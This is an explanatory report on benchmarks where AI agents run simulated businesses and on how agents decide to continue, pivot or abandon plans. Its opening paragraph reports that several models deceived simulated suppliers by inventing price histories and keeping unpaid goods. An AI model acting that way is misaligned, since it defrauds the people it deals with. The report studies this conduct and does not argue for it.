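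Some of the money came from conduct that real suppliers probably wouldn't tolerate. Andon Labs found that all three of the newest models deceived suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A language model writes the suppliers' replies in this simulation, and *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) objects that such a supplier can reward promises no real one would believe. The rising scores may therefore partly reflect skill at persuading another language model, but we can't tell from the bank balances to what extent.

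### A software company for 500 days

Chen and colleagues built CEO-Bench, a simulation in which explicit rules produce almost all outcomes. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. The agent can take any number of actions in each simulated week. It has 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, advertising, research, managing server capacity and negotiating with large customers, plus a database of 19 tables. It works by writing and running programs, much as an analyst at a software firm would.

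The agent can't see what its customers want. There are 26 groups of them, some of which it can discover only by paying for market research, and each customer has a private budget and private standards. An ordinary customer i accepts a plan at price C if the price is within budget and

Qᵢ ≥ Rᵢ(C)

Here Qᵢ is the quality the customer perceives and Rᵢ(C) is the lowest quality they will accept at that price, a minimum that rises with the price. Overloaded servers, slow support and advertisements inside the product all lower Qᵢ. The agent cannot observe either quantity and has to infer both from sign-ups, cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network. Customers reconsider when their next bill is due, so a cut in support spending can look like a pure saving for weeks before the cancellations arrive.

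Competitors also raise what customers expect. Part of the rise follows a preset schedule, and part equals u × I, where I is the total improvement the agent has made to its product and u is a random number between 0.2 and 0.5. If the agent has improved quality by 10 points, customers expect 2 to 5 points more, and only the remainder is an advantage. Competitors are slower to copy improvements aimed at particular customer groups. Customers' tastes and the wider economy also drift, so a price that worked in the first quarter may be wrong by the third.

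Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows the top results, a few instructive lower-ranked results, and that of a simple program that used no language model.

| Agent | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program | $15.76 million | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
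| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run but lost nearly all of it. Three models avoided bankruptcy in every run, but the most successful of them, Qwen 3.7 Max, lost more than 60% of its money even in its best run. Ranked only by how often they avoided bankruptcy, these three models would place above Fable 5.

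The fixed-rule program sets its prices, usage limits and product tiers once. It concentrates advertising and product development on a few customer groups and adjusts only server capacity, based on recent use. It beat every agent, but the comparison favors it because the researchers tried many settings of the program and reported the best, while each agent had to find a strategy as its money ran out. The result shows that a simple, profitable strategy existed and that no model found one as good, but not that a fixed rule would beat Fable 5 in an unfamiliar market.

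Chen and colleagues designed a changing world so that success would require constant revision, but the program got the highest score while revising almost nothing. A good enough initial choice of customers and prices may matter more in this simulation than the ability to adapt later.

### Different ways to run the same company

The agents' notes and customer numbers show quite different strategies. Fable 5 kept revising its plan until late in its best run. Its customers were fairly few and mostly from one group of individual customers, and it kept them into the final week. It spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs.

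Opus 4.8 tried many things early and built a larger customer base than Fable 5. Once it had built up a cash reserve, it became passive and collected what it could from existing customers. By the middle of the simulation it had no customers left, and from then on it just held its cash. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then reduced its customer base to zero by day 420. The owner of a real firm would want to know why the agent had closed the business, but the scoring encourages this to some extent, since a company with $11 million and no customers scores higher than a healthy one with $10 million.

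Opus 4.7 cut back much sooner. In its notes, it repeatedly wrote about spending less, waiting and protecting cash. But the company still had fixed costs while it waited and was doing little to win customers, so even in its best run the agent lost 93% of its cash.

Every week, each agent also had to forecast its cash balance four weeks ahead. These forecasts are useful because an agent that predicts $900,000 and finds $700,000 has a clear sign that something in its plan is wrong. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three weak models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. By day 469, Fable 5 was using a detailed model of when bills fell due and how many customers would leave. Its central forecast for its final balance was $12.60 million, and it finished with $12.63 million, but the balance was hardly changing by then and a guess of no change would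 have been nearly as close.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also wrote more "if-then" plans, which set out what to do if, say, cancellations exceeded a certain level. Chen and colleagues measured this partly by counting the word "if" in the notes. This is a crude method, and the result may reflect only that stronger models write more careful notes.

### What changed the results, and how far to trust them

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the business, weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and removing them altogether made it much easier. Having to respond to competitors therefore accounts for a good part of the difficulty. In a simulation shortened to 50 days, no model tested finished above its starting balance. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that agents are weak even at short-term goals. It could also mean that 50 days is too short to earn back the cost of finding customers, much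 as three days was for Bottleneck Labs' agents.

Results depended heavily on the harness. Most tests used a minimal one that cleared the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and kept only the instructions and a file of notes. When the researchers instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two commercial programming harnesses, both agents took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than they had with the minimal harness. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software work caused this, but they couldn't fully inspect the harnesses.

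The ranking is provisional, partly because each model had only three runs. If a model goes bankrupt in one of three runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true bankruptcy rate stretches from about 1% to 91%. Every run also used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, so a model whose strategy happened to suit this market would look better than it is. The headline figures and most of the analysis of behaviour come from each model's best run. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is $11.3 million, but its average is about $3.8 million if its two bankruptcies count as zero. An operator handing over a single company should care more about the average and the bankruptcies than about the best of three runs. The published results also predate the GPT-6 models, which may well do better.

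### Notes that the agent has to keep

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on memory. The agent runs a startup for a year with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. It accepts contracts, assigns staff and pays salaries that rise with every completed job. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns of the agent's history. Anything older is lost unless the agent has written it on a scratchpad, which the harness includes in every later turn.

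About a third of the clients are bad. Once the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs the agent 35% of the advertised fee. Bad clients offer attractive fees, so the agent can identify them only from its record of failed jobs. An agent that doesn't write down which clients were bad may make the same mistake every few weeks.

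Of 12 models with three runs each, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging $1.27 million. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, averaged $1.21 million at about a tenth of the inference cost. Seven models finished below their starting capital on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. According to He and colleagues, failure to detect bad clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. In two thirds of the runs, the agent never wrote down a client to avoid. Use of the scratchpad was the best predictor of success, though stronger models may do more of everything, including taking notes.

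Agents didn't always follow the rules they wrote down. In turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should take one job at a time and first check that its staff could finish it. In turn 8 it accepted four jobs without checking any. Grok 4.20 recorded that it was nearly out of money, then, with enough left for six days, took a job from a client whose jobs it had never managed to complete. Even Opus 4.6 once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist.

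He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. That seems right for Grok, but Sonnet's case is less clear. Every agent had standing instructions, which the harness repeated each turn, to run several jobs at once when possible, and Sonnet's own rule contradicted them. Sonnet may have dropped a sensible rule because it conflicted with its operator's instructions, which is a different problem from forgetting the rule.

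When the researchers let agents remember the last 30 turns instead of 20, three of four models earned more, but all four did worse at higher settings. Together with the collapses in the first Vending-Bench, this suggests that how an agent uses information matters at least as much as the amount that fits in its context window.

### Two simulated trading businesses

A business that trades in physical goods can tie up its money in stock, a risk that a software company mostly avoids. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) and a simulated year to run up to four online shops, with products and suppliers modelled on data from Alibaba's marketplaces. About a quarter of the suppliers are frauds. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and what prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words, so it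 is much harder for an agent to win by sweet-talking a supplier.

Each of 18 models ran the simulated year five times. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with an average of 1.43 million yuan, followed by Fable 5 with 805,000. GPT-5.5 came third with 702,000, despite going bankrupt in two of its five runs. Fan and colleagues work on Alibaba's Qwen team and include their own models in the ranking, but competitors' models took the first four places, so the profits show no obvious sign of favouritism.

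Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, and the usual cause was stock that the agent bought and never sold. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops with stock in January and was bankrupt by May. Payment delays added to the risk, because the marketplace holds a customer's payment for nine days and the agent then has to transfer it to the bank. A company goes bankrupt after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn account, and this happened to GPT-5.5 in two runs by day 17, before any of its income had arrived. Across all the runs there were 177 overdrawn mornings, and on 66 of them the agent could have covered the shortfall by transferring money it already had in its marketplace account.

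The agents learned little over the year. When they reordered the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a better price over time. Only 2% of their actions involved the permanent notes, and about a third of their searches of the catalogue and supplier list repeated an earlier one. Most of their agreements with fraudulent suppliers were for an item they had bought from the same supplier more than once. This is partly understandable, because the agents weren't told which supplier had sent a bad batch unless they investigated. But fraud rarely decided the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol spent more than 18% of its order money with fraudulent suppliers and still finished first, because most of the goods arrived and could be sold.

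Business Arena, by another Alibaba team, has an agent buy goods from suppliers and sell them to business customers in several countries. Tariffs, shipping costs and demand change over time, and the agent needs official approval to trade in some markets. Pan and colleagues gave 15 models $80,000 per run and ran each model ten times, which makes their averages the most reliable of those discussed here. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with $188,488, and MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, did worst with $20,856. Just over half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in all ten runs.

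Agents lost money in several ways. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its capital while daily costs continued, much like Opus 4.7 in the software company. Others bought goods that didn't sell. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country, although it had recognised that costs differed, and 98 of its 142 orders brought in less than the goods cost to buy and deliver. Its fines for trading without the required approvals averaged $51,750 per run, nearly two thirds of its starting money.

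Some agents did recover from a mistaken plan. On day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It kept the business going by stopping the program that had been running its shop, selling off the slow goods, pausing advertising and having buyers pay for freight and tariffs. Pan and colleagues chose this run as an example and don't say how often agents in that position recover.

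As in CEO-Bench, a conventional program beat all the models. The researchers' best strategy earned $436,195, more than twice Gemini's average, by repeatedly updating its estimates of demand from sales and market evidence. It used only information the agents could see, but its designers had built the market and knew what kind of evidence to look for.

| Simulation | Business and starting money | Runs per model | Special difficulty | Best model's result | Common cause of failure |
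|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Vending machine, $500 | 5 or 6 | Exploitative suppliers, late deliveries | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 on average | Overpaying and too much trust in early examples |
| CEO-Bench | Software company, $1 million | 3 | Hidden preferences, delayed effects, adapting competitors | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million in its best run | Cash runs out before growth pays for itself |
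| YC-Bench | Startup, $200,000 | 3 | Short memory, bad clients | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million on average | Repeated work for bad clients |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online shops, 100,000 yuan | 5 | Fraudulent suppliers, delayed payment | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.43 million yuan on average | Unsold stock |
| Business Arena | Cross-border wholesale shop, $80,000 | 10 | Changing tariffs, official approvals | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $188,488 on average | Idle or trapped capital, thin margins, fines |

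### From a simulated firm to a real one

Success in one simulated business is a poor guide to success in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but fourteenth of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where it went bankrupt in two of five runs. It also went bankrupt in two of three runs of YC-Bench, where it never used the scratchpad. Differences in harness and instructions may explain part of this. Still, when a model's rank changes this much between two simulated trading businesses, there is no reason to expect it to carry over to a real business such as a café in Stockholm.

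Simulations are better than real shops at finding causes because researchers can change one thing and hold everything else fixed, which no real shop could do. Pan and colleagues compared simulated programs that differed in a single habit. Choosing products by evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than the better of two crude buying rules, and setting prices that covered all costs while sustaining sales earned $50,300 more than using extreme markups. These results apply to a real market only as far as it resembles the simulated one.

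A simulated year is also a much shorter test of an agent's coherence than a real one. Opus 4.6 took about 70 minutes on average to complete a year of YC-Bench, and Opus 4.7 finished a year of E-Commerce Bench in 432 turns, little more than one a day. A real shop would produce far more emails, interruptions and chances for the agent to go wrong in a year. The simulated accounts also leave out the cost of inference, which was $265 for Fable 5's best run of CEO-Bench.

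The largest difference from real business is probably that simulated customers exist by design. In CEO-Bench the product is a number for quality, and some people among the 26 groups will pay for it if the agent gets the price and advertising right. The agent never has to decide what to make, and no website blocks it as a bot. In Andon Labs' contest of real online businesses, several ventures found no buyers. A failure in a simulation is therefore more informative than a success. An agent that ignores its own notes or leaves money in the wrong account in a simulation will probably do the same in a real firm, where it would also have to find out whether anyone wants what it sells.

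## When should a failing plan be changed or abandoned?

An agent can give up a plan too early or too late, and its bank balance won't always show which. For example, an agent running a kiosk might close it on good evidence a week before a large new tenant moves in. Another agent might ignore months of losses and be rescued by the same tenant. We have to judge each agent by what it should have done with the evidence it had at the time.

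### Looking only forward

Economists usually recommend estimating what each option is worth from now on and choosing the best one. For a struggling venture, the options are normally to continue, change the plan or stop. The comparison excludes money already spent, because no option can recover it. If the kiosk agent has spent $6,000 on a sandwich counter, that money is gone whether the agent keeps selling sandwiches, switches to soup or closes.

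Past purchases may still matter if they can be resold. If somebody would pay $1,500 for the counter, that counts in favour of stopping. A future bill that must be paid under every option is no reason to choose one over another. Andon Market had 31 months of its lease left after five months of trading, or $232,500 in rent. If the landlord could hold Andon Labs to all of it, closing the shop would save no rent. Even if opening the shop had been a mistake, it would then make sense to keep it open as long as sales covered the goods, wages and other costs that closing would avoid.

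### Three weak weeks

Suppose an agent launches a product that it thinks is good with probability 0.6. A good product has a weak week of sales with probability 0.3, and a bad one with probability 0.8. Continuing to the end is worth $50,000 if the product is good and −$10,000 if it is bad, while stopping is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the product is good, a weak week changes it to

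p′ = 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.8(1 − p))

and the expected value of continuing is

V = 50,000p − 10,000(1 − p) = 60,000p − 10,000

V is zero when p is one sixth, so an agent that had to make a final decision today should continue if p is higher than that and stop if it is lower.

| Weak weeks in a row | Probability that the product is good | Value of continuing to the end | Value of one more week and a fresh decision, before that week's cost |
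|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | +$26,000 | $26,000 |
| 1 | 0.36 | +$11,600 | $11,600 |
| 2 | 0.174 | +$450 | $4,450 |
| 3 | 0.073 | −$5,600 | $712 |
| 4 | 0.029 | −$8,270 | $0 |

One weak week is no reason to stop, even though it cuts the value of the venture by more than half. After three weak weeks, committing to the end would be a clear mistake, but instead of closing that day, the agent can trade for another week and decide after seeing the sales. The probability that the next week is strong is 0.073 × 0.7 + 0.927 × 0.2, or about 0.237. A strong week would raise the probability that the product is good to 0.217, and continuing would then be worth about $3,010. After another weak week, the agent would stop and lose nothing further. The extra week is therefore worth 0.237 × $3,010, or about $712, before its cost. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to decide later with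 better information.

Whether the agent should take the extra week depends on what the week costs. In Bottleneck Labs' seven-model run, inference averaged $135 per agent per day. At that price a week costs $945 and the agent should stop at once, but it would be right to continue if a week of trading cost $300 in all.

The last column also shows when more evidence is useless. After one weak week, one more week of evidence adds nothing, because the agent would continue whatever the result. A review after two more weeks would add about $2,500, because the agent would stop if both were weak. After four weak weeks, even a strong fifth week would leave the probability at 0.094, still below one sixth.

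Suppose the agent could pivot to a different group of customers, and that this is worth $4,000 after the cost of switching. After two weak weeks, pivoting is much better than committing to the current plan, which is worth only $450. But if the pivot will still be available next week, it is better to wait, because the agent could then commit to the current plan after a strong week or pivot after a weak one. Having both options is worth about $7,300 before the week's cost. Waiting loses this advantage if the other customers are about to sign with a competitor, or if the agent has too little money left to pay for both the extra week and the switch.

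### Reconsidering too often

Reconsidering a plan every morning would also be a mistake, even if fresh evidence has value. In the example, a good product has a weak week three times in ten, so an agent that dropped its product after any weak week would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of abandoning a good one within four weeks. Frequent changes also leave too little data to judge each version. The kiosk with uneven daily takings needed about 100 days before its average loss could be distinguished from chance, and a new menu every fortnight would restart that count each time. The agent running the GutCheck app changed its price six times in 12 hours, so it could hardly have learned what effect any of the prices had.

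The philosopher Michael Bratman made a more general case for sticking to plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, someone who intends to do something has settled whether to do it and can make other plans that depend on it. Once the kiosk agent has settled on selling coffee through the winter, it can agree a three-month price with the supplier, set the part-time worker's hours, and spend its sessions on how to sell coffee rather than whether to. Because real agents have limited time and attention for deliberation, Bratman held that it is often rational not to reconsider an intention unless something gives a reason to, although this habit will sometimes lead an agent to carry out a plan it would have rejected on reconsideration. For a language model, every review adds to the inference bill and takes up room in the context window.

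In 1991 the computer scientists David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured how an agent's commitment to its plans affected its performance. Their agents, simple programs that long predate language models, moved around a simulated grid where holes appeared and vanished. An agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished, and planning a route took time. "Bold" agents carried out a whole plan before thinking again, while "cautious" ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time on reviews that altered nothing, but they did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had gone. Performance also depended on how much the agent knew about the grid and how reliably its actions worked.

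This may help explain why the fixed-rule program won in CEO-Bench. Perhaps the market there changed too slowly, relative to the pace of decisions, for constant revision to help.

An ideal agent would reconsider its plan exactly when doing so would change what it does. It usually can't know that without reconsidering, so it needs a quicker test. Kinny and Georgeff's experiments supported one in which an agent keeps to its plan but reviews it when a particular event occurs, such as the disappearance of the hole it is heading for. For an agent running a shop, the event might be two weak weeks in a row, a price rise from the main supplier or a large tenant moving out. A review date fixed in advance, like the one Tally set for day 14, can catch slow changes that don't trigger an event-based review.

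### Escalation of commitment

People often break the forward-looking rule by putting more into a plan because it has gone badly. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied this with 240 business students playing a company's financial officer. Some chose which division of the company should receive research money, while others were told that a different officer had already chosen. Each student then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and allocated a second sum.

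When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about 65% of the new money, significantly more than students who had inherited the choice. When the division had done well, it made no difference who had chosen it. Giving more money to a struggling division can be sensible, so the 65% isn't irrational in itself. The gap between the groups matters more, because both had the same information about the company, and who made the first decision doesn't affect what the division will earn next. Staw explained the gap as self-justification, since a second investment lets people go on believing that the first was right.

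Escalation of commitment is a well-known effect, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Singer and Singer repeated the failing-division condition in the 1980s, 96 participants gave the division only 46% of the money on average. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study whose methods and predictions were registered in advance, found partial support. Experience may also matter. The more dry wells geologists read about in oil-drilling scenarios, the less willing they were to pay for another and the less likely they thought it was to produce oil. They seem to have treated past failures as evidence about the ground.

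Escalation of commitment is a real risk, but not one to assume in every case, and we can't tell from experiments on students whether a language model shares it. One common remedy is to have someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. This makes sense if self-justification is the cause, because a reviewer who didn't choose the plan has no need to defend it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the remedy in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management* and found conditional support for it.

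### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Founders of new companies face the same choice between continuing, pivoting and quitting, and researchers have run randomised trials to test whether training helps them choose better. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reported the first trial, which involved 116 Italian startups. A later paper with almost the same title, *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024), combined that trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total.

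In each trial, researchers randomly assigned founders to the special training or a control group. Both groups had the same number of sessions and learned the same tools, such as customer interviews, surveys and A/B tests, which compare two versions of an offer. The control group could use the tools as it liked. The treated founders learned to write down a theory of why their business would work, derive predictions from it, test them and revise the theory. One treated founder, who sold consumer electronics, believed that customers cared about solving a problem, not about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and the others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards came to make up a third of his business.

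Research assistants then phoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months (nine months in London). They counted a pivot as radical if the firm made a major change to what it offered or who it sold to. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting the project | 9.8 percentage points more likely | 0.001 |
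| Time of quitting | 2.7 weeks earlier on average | 0.009 |
| Number of radical pivots | 0.05 fewer, no clear effect | 0.486 |
| Exactly one radical pivot | 8.3 percentage points more likely | 0.003 |
| More than two radical pivots | 3.7 percentage points less likely | 0.001 |
| Revenue | €6,999 higher | 0.030 |

The results on pivoting are the most relevant to agents. Training increased the number of pivots in the first trial but not in the later ones. Across all four trials, the trained founders changed direction about as often on average as the others, but more of them did so just once and fewer did so repeatedly.

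The revenue result is less certain. Many firms earned nothing, while one earned €1.49 million. With about 380 firms in each group, that firm alone raised its group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the estimated effect. The estimate was positive in all four trials but clearly different from zero only in Turin.

Camuffo and colleagues explain the pattern with a rule much like the one in the worked example. A founder commits to an idea if its probability of success is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder pivots if they expect the next idea to clear the threshold, and quits if they don't. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training raised the threshold by making founders more aware of what could go wrong, and also helped them rank their ideas and try the best ones first. A higher threshold would lead more founders to quit, and better ranking would lead founders to pivot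 once, early on, rather than many times. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

Quitting more often isn't better in itself. In the worked example, the right threshold is a probability of one sixth. An agent that required one half would close after the first weak week and give up a venture worth $11,600. *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* (Coali, Gambardella and Novelli, 2024) examines whether trained founders quit the right projects, using data on 382 founders from the second Milan trial and the Turin trial. After 66 weeks, 45.3% of the trained founders had quit, compared with 31.8% of the control group. Within the first eight weeks, the trained founders had also lowered their estimates of their projects' value, while the control group's estimates barely changed until later.

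Two checks suggested that the trained founders weren't simply too critical. Among the abandoned projects, 1.2% of those from trained founders had received outside funding, against 1.6% in the control group. Given how many founders quit, each percentage represents a single project, so this comparison provides almost no evidence. In the better check, two consultants who didn't know which founders had received the training scored 330 of the original pitches. The projects that trained founders dropped scored no higher than those the control group dropped. But projects that later won funding scored only slightly higher than those that didn't (40.4 against 37.1 out of 100), so the scores could easily miss a real difference in quality.

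The results from about five years later are stronger evidence. By then, the control group had quit more projects in total than the trained group, and the trained founders' projects were more likely to have led to a launched company. If training had made founders discard good projects, we would expect the reverse. More likely, many founders in the control group also decided to quit, but later and after spending more time and money. However, about a quarter of the founders didn't answer the last survey, so the researchers had to judge from online evidence whether those projects were still active.

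An agent could adopt much of this method by writing the theory, the prediction and the date of the test into its notes before it sees the sales. In a session three months later, it could then compare the results with those notes. All the participants in these trials were people, so the trials don't show how much an agent would gain.

### Where the rule gives no clear answer

The calculation for the three weak weeks uses probabilities given in the example. In a new venture the agent would have to guess them, and its decision can depend on the guess. Suppose new products take time to catch on, so that a good one has a weak week with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. After three weak weeks the product would still be good with probability 0.27, and continuing would be worth about +$6,100 instead of −$5,600. The calculation also treats each week as separate evidence. If roadworks outside the door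 caused all three weak weeks, they are little more evidence than one such week, and the agent should be much slower to stop.

An agent can check how much its decision depends on a guess by redoing the calculation with other plausible numbers. If the decision changes, an agent running a shop, for example, may learn more from asking twenty passers-by why they didn't come in than from another week of sales.

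Coali and colleagues accept that collecting evidence may be unfeasible for an idea that is new to the world, since customers have nothing to compare it with. They also say that under extreme uncertainty it may take too much work to go through all the possible scenarios, and a founder might then do better without a theory. They leave it to later research to establish where these limits lie, so they offer little guidance to an operator who has to decide soon.

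The rule also needs an agreed measure of what a venture is worth. GPT-5.6 Sol did well by CEO-Bench's measure despite ending with no customers. The landlord who wanted a cheap place for tenants to eat might accept losing $500 a month on the kiosk, but not $5,000. Only the landlord can set that limit. An agent told only to make a profit would close a shop that its operator wanted to keep.

The hardest problem is that the rule can only choose among options somebody has thought of. The kiosk agent might compare selling sandwiches, selling only coffee and closing, and correctly conclude that closing is best. But it may never have considered taking orders the day before for meetings upstairs, which would bring in sales with almost no waste. In Camuffo and colleagues' version of the rule, the founder has to estimate how good the next idea will be before exploring it, with little except past searches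 as a guide. An agent that has looked for weeks without finding anything better has some reason to stop, though it may have been looking in the wrong places.

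## Do today's AI agents notice that a plan is mistaken and correct it?

To correct orders based on the old brochure, the kiosk agent has to notice that sales are below its forecast, trace the shortfall to the number of people in the building, accept a lower figure, order less, and leave a note that stops a later session from using the brochure again. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, usually in programming or search tasks, where they know the right answer and can see where an agent goes wrong.

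### Noticing that the work is going badly

An agent has little reason to revise a plan that it expects to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the chance that another copy of the same model had solved a programming task. Across 100 difficult tasks, the estimates for finished work averaged 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, which solved 35%; 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 22%; and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 27%.

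The researchers also asked for estimates at three points during each attempt. Confidence fell in 97% of Opus 4.5's attempts and 71% of GPT-5.2 Codex's, but it fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. An operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts as well as failed ones.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced the share of failed attempts it rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%. Each review cost about twice as much. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the new instruction lowered the estimates for successful and failed attempts equally. With the other two models, estimates fell more for failed attempts, but that difference could be due to chance.

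Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with $1 for a success and a $1 penalty for a failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models made fairly sensible choices given their own estimates of whether they would succeed, but those estimates were too high. An agent that overestimates its chances could likewise apply the stopping rule for a failing venture correctly and still continue too long.

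Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks, whereas Kaddour's team saw confidence fall. This may be because Barkan's agents were rating their own work in progress while Kaddour's were reading another copy's record, but the tasks and models also differed. Operators may also learn more by asking agents to rate their ability and the effort a task requires. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models and found that these ratings predicted success better than stated confidence did.

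Some agents hardly look at their results. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 managed a simulated company's finances. It examined the situation at the start, relied on increasingly outdated data for the next 27 months, and then did nothing until the cash ran out. In another run, Qwen3.5 made repeated forecasts but almost never closed the company's books. It had planned optimistically without checking internal records, and it put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.

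### Finding the cause

An agent that notices a shortfall still has to explain it. The evidence on this step comes mostly from people reading through failed runs.

*OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro in simulated environments that required it to form and test hypotheses. In 38 of them, the agent committed early to a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. In 27, it failed to use evidence it had already gathered, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

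A late correction may also miss the cause. *PIVOT* (2026) found that errors in long tasks appeared when agents wrote their final plan, but the runs had become impossible to rescue several steps earlier. Correcting the finished plan therefore didn't fix the original mistake. A kiosk agent that cuts one day's order without checking the brochure figure would have the same problem the next day.

### Revising a belief

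An agent may keep a false belief because it never looks for contrary evidence or because it finds the evidence and doesn't accept it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) distinguished between these causes by recording which documents each model retrieved and opened. They asked ten models questions about small fictional worlds they had built, each consisting of 19 to 29 short documents.

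In one experiment, a user suggested a wrong answer at the start. In another, the agent's history contained ten steps that led to a dead end, and the researchers compared this with a neutral history of the same length and form. The table shows the changes in percentage points, and negative numbers mean the outcome improved. Fable 5 is missing because its safety filter blocked the invented histories and too many of its answers in the first experiment were unusable.

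| Model | Fall in correct answers after a wrong suggestion | Fall in retrieval of contrary evidence | Fall in changes of strategy after a dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 5.0 |
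| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

After a wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Sol retrieved contrary evidence much less often. GLM-5 retrieved it as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so better search alone would not have been enough to prevent the errors. Instructions to seek out contrary evidence had mixed results, and in some cases agents opened more of it but became less accurate.

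Opening a document that supported the right answer didn't always keep an agent from adopting a wrong one. In a third experiment, the first search result was a document supporting a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol adopted that answer in 69% of the 193 runs in which it had also opened the document supporting the right one. Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the right document, but it didn't open that document in another 142 runs, and it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of those.

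These documents were typically 17 or 18 words long and contained clear evidence, so an agent running a shop has a harder job. The wrong suggestion also came from the user, so some models may have been deferring to the user rather than misjudging the evidence.

### Giving up a failing course

Eight of the nine models changed strategy less often after a dead end than after a neutral history, although the smallest differences were only a handful of runs. A neutral history alone had no effect except on Qwen3-Next, so the length of the record was not the main problem. Describing the failed work as the agent's own rather than somebody else's also made no detectable difference.

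The models' persistence therefore doesn't look like the self-justification that Staw saw in his students. That could weaken the usual remedy of bringing in a fresh reviewer, because a second agent that reads the whole history of failed attempts may be almost as likely as the first to continue them.

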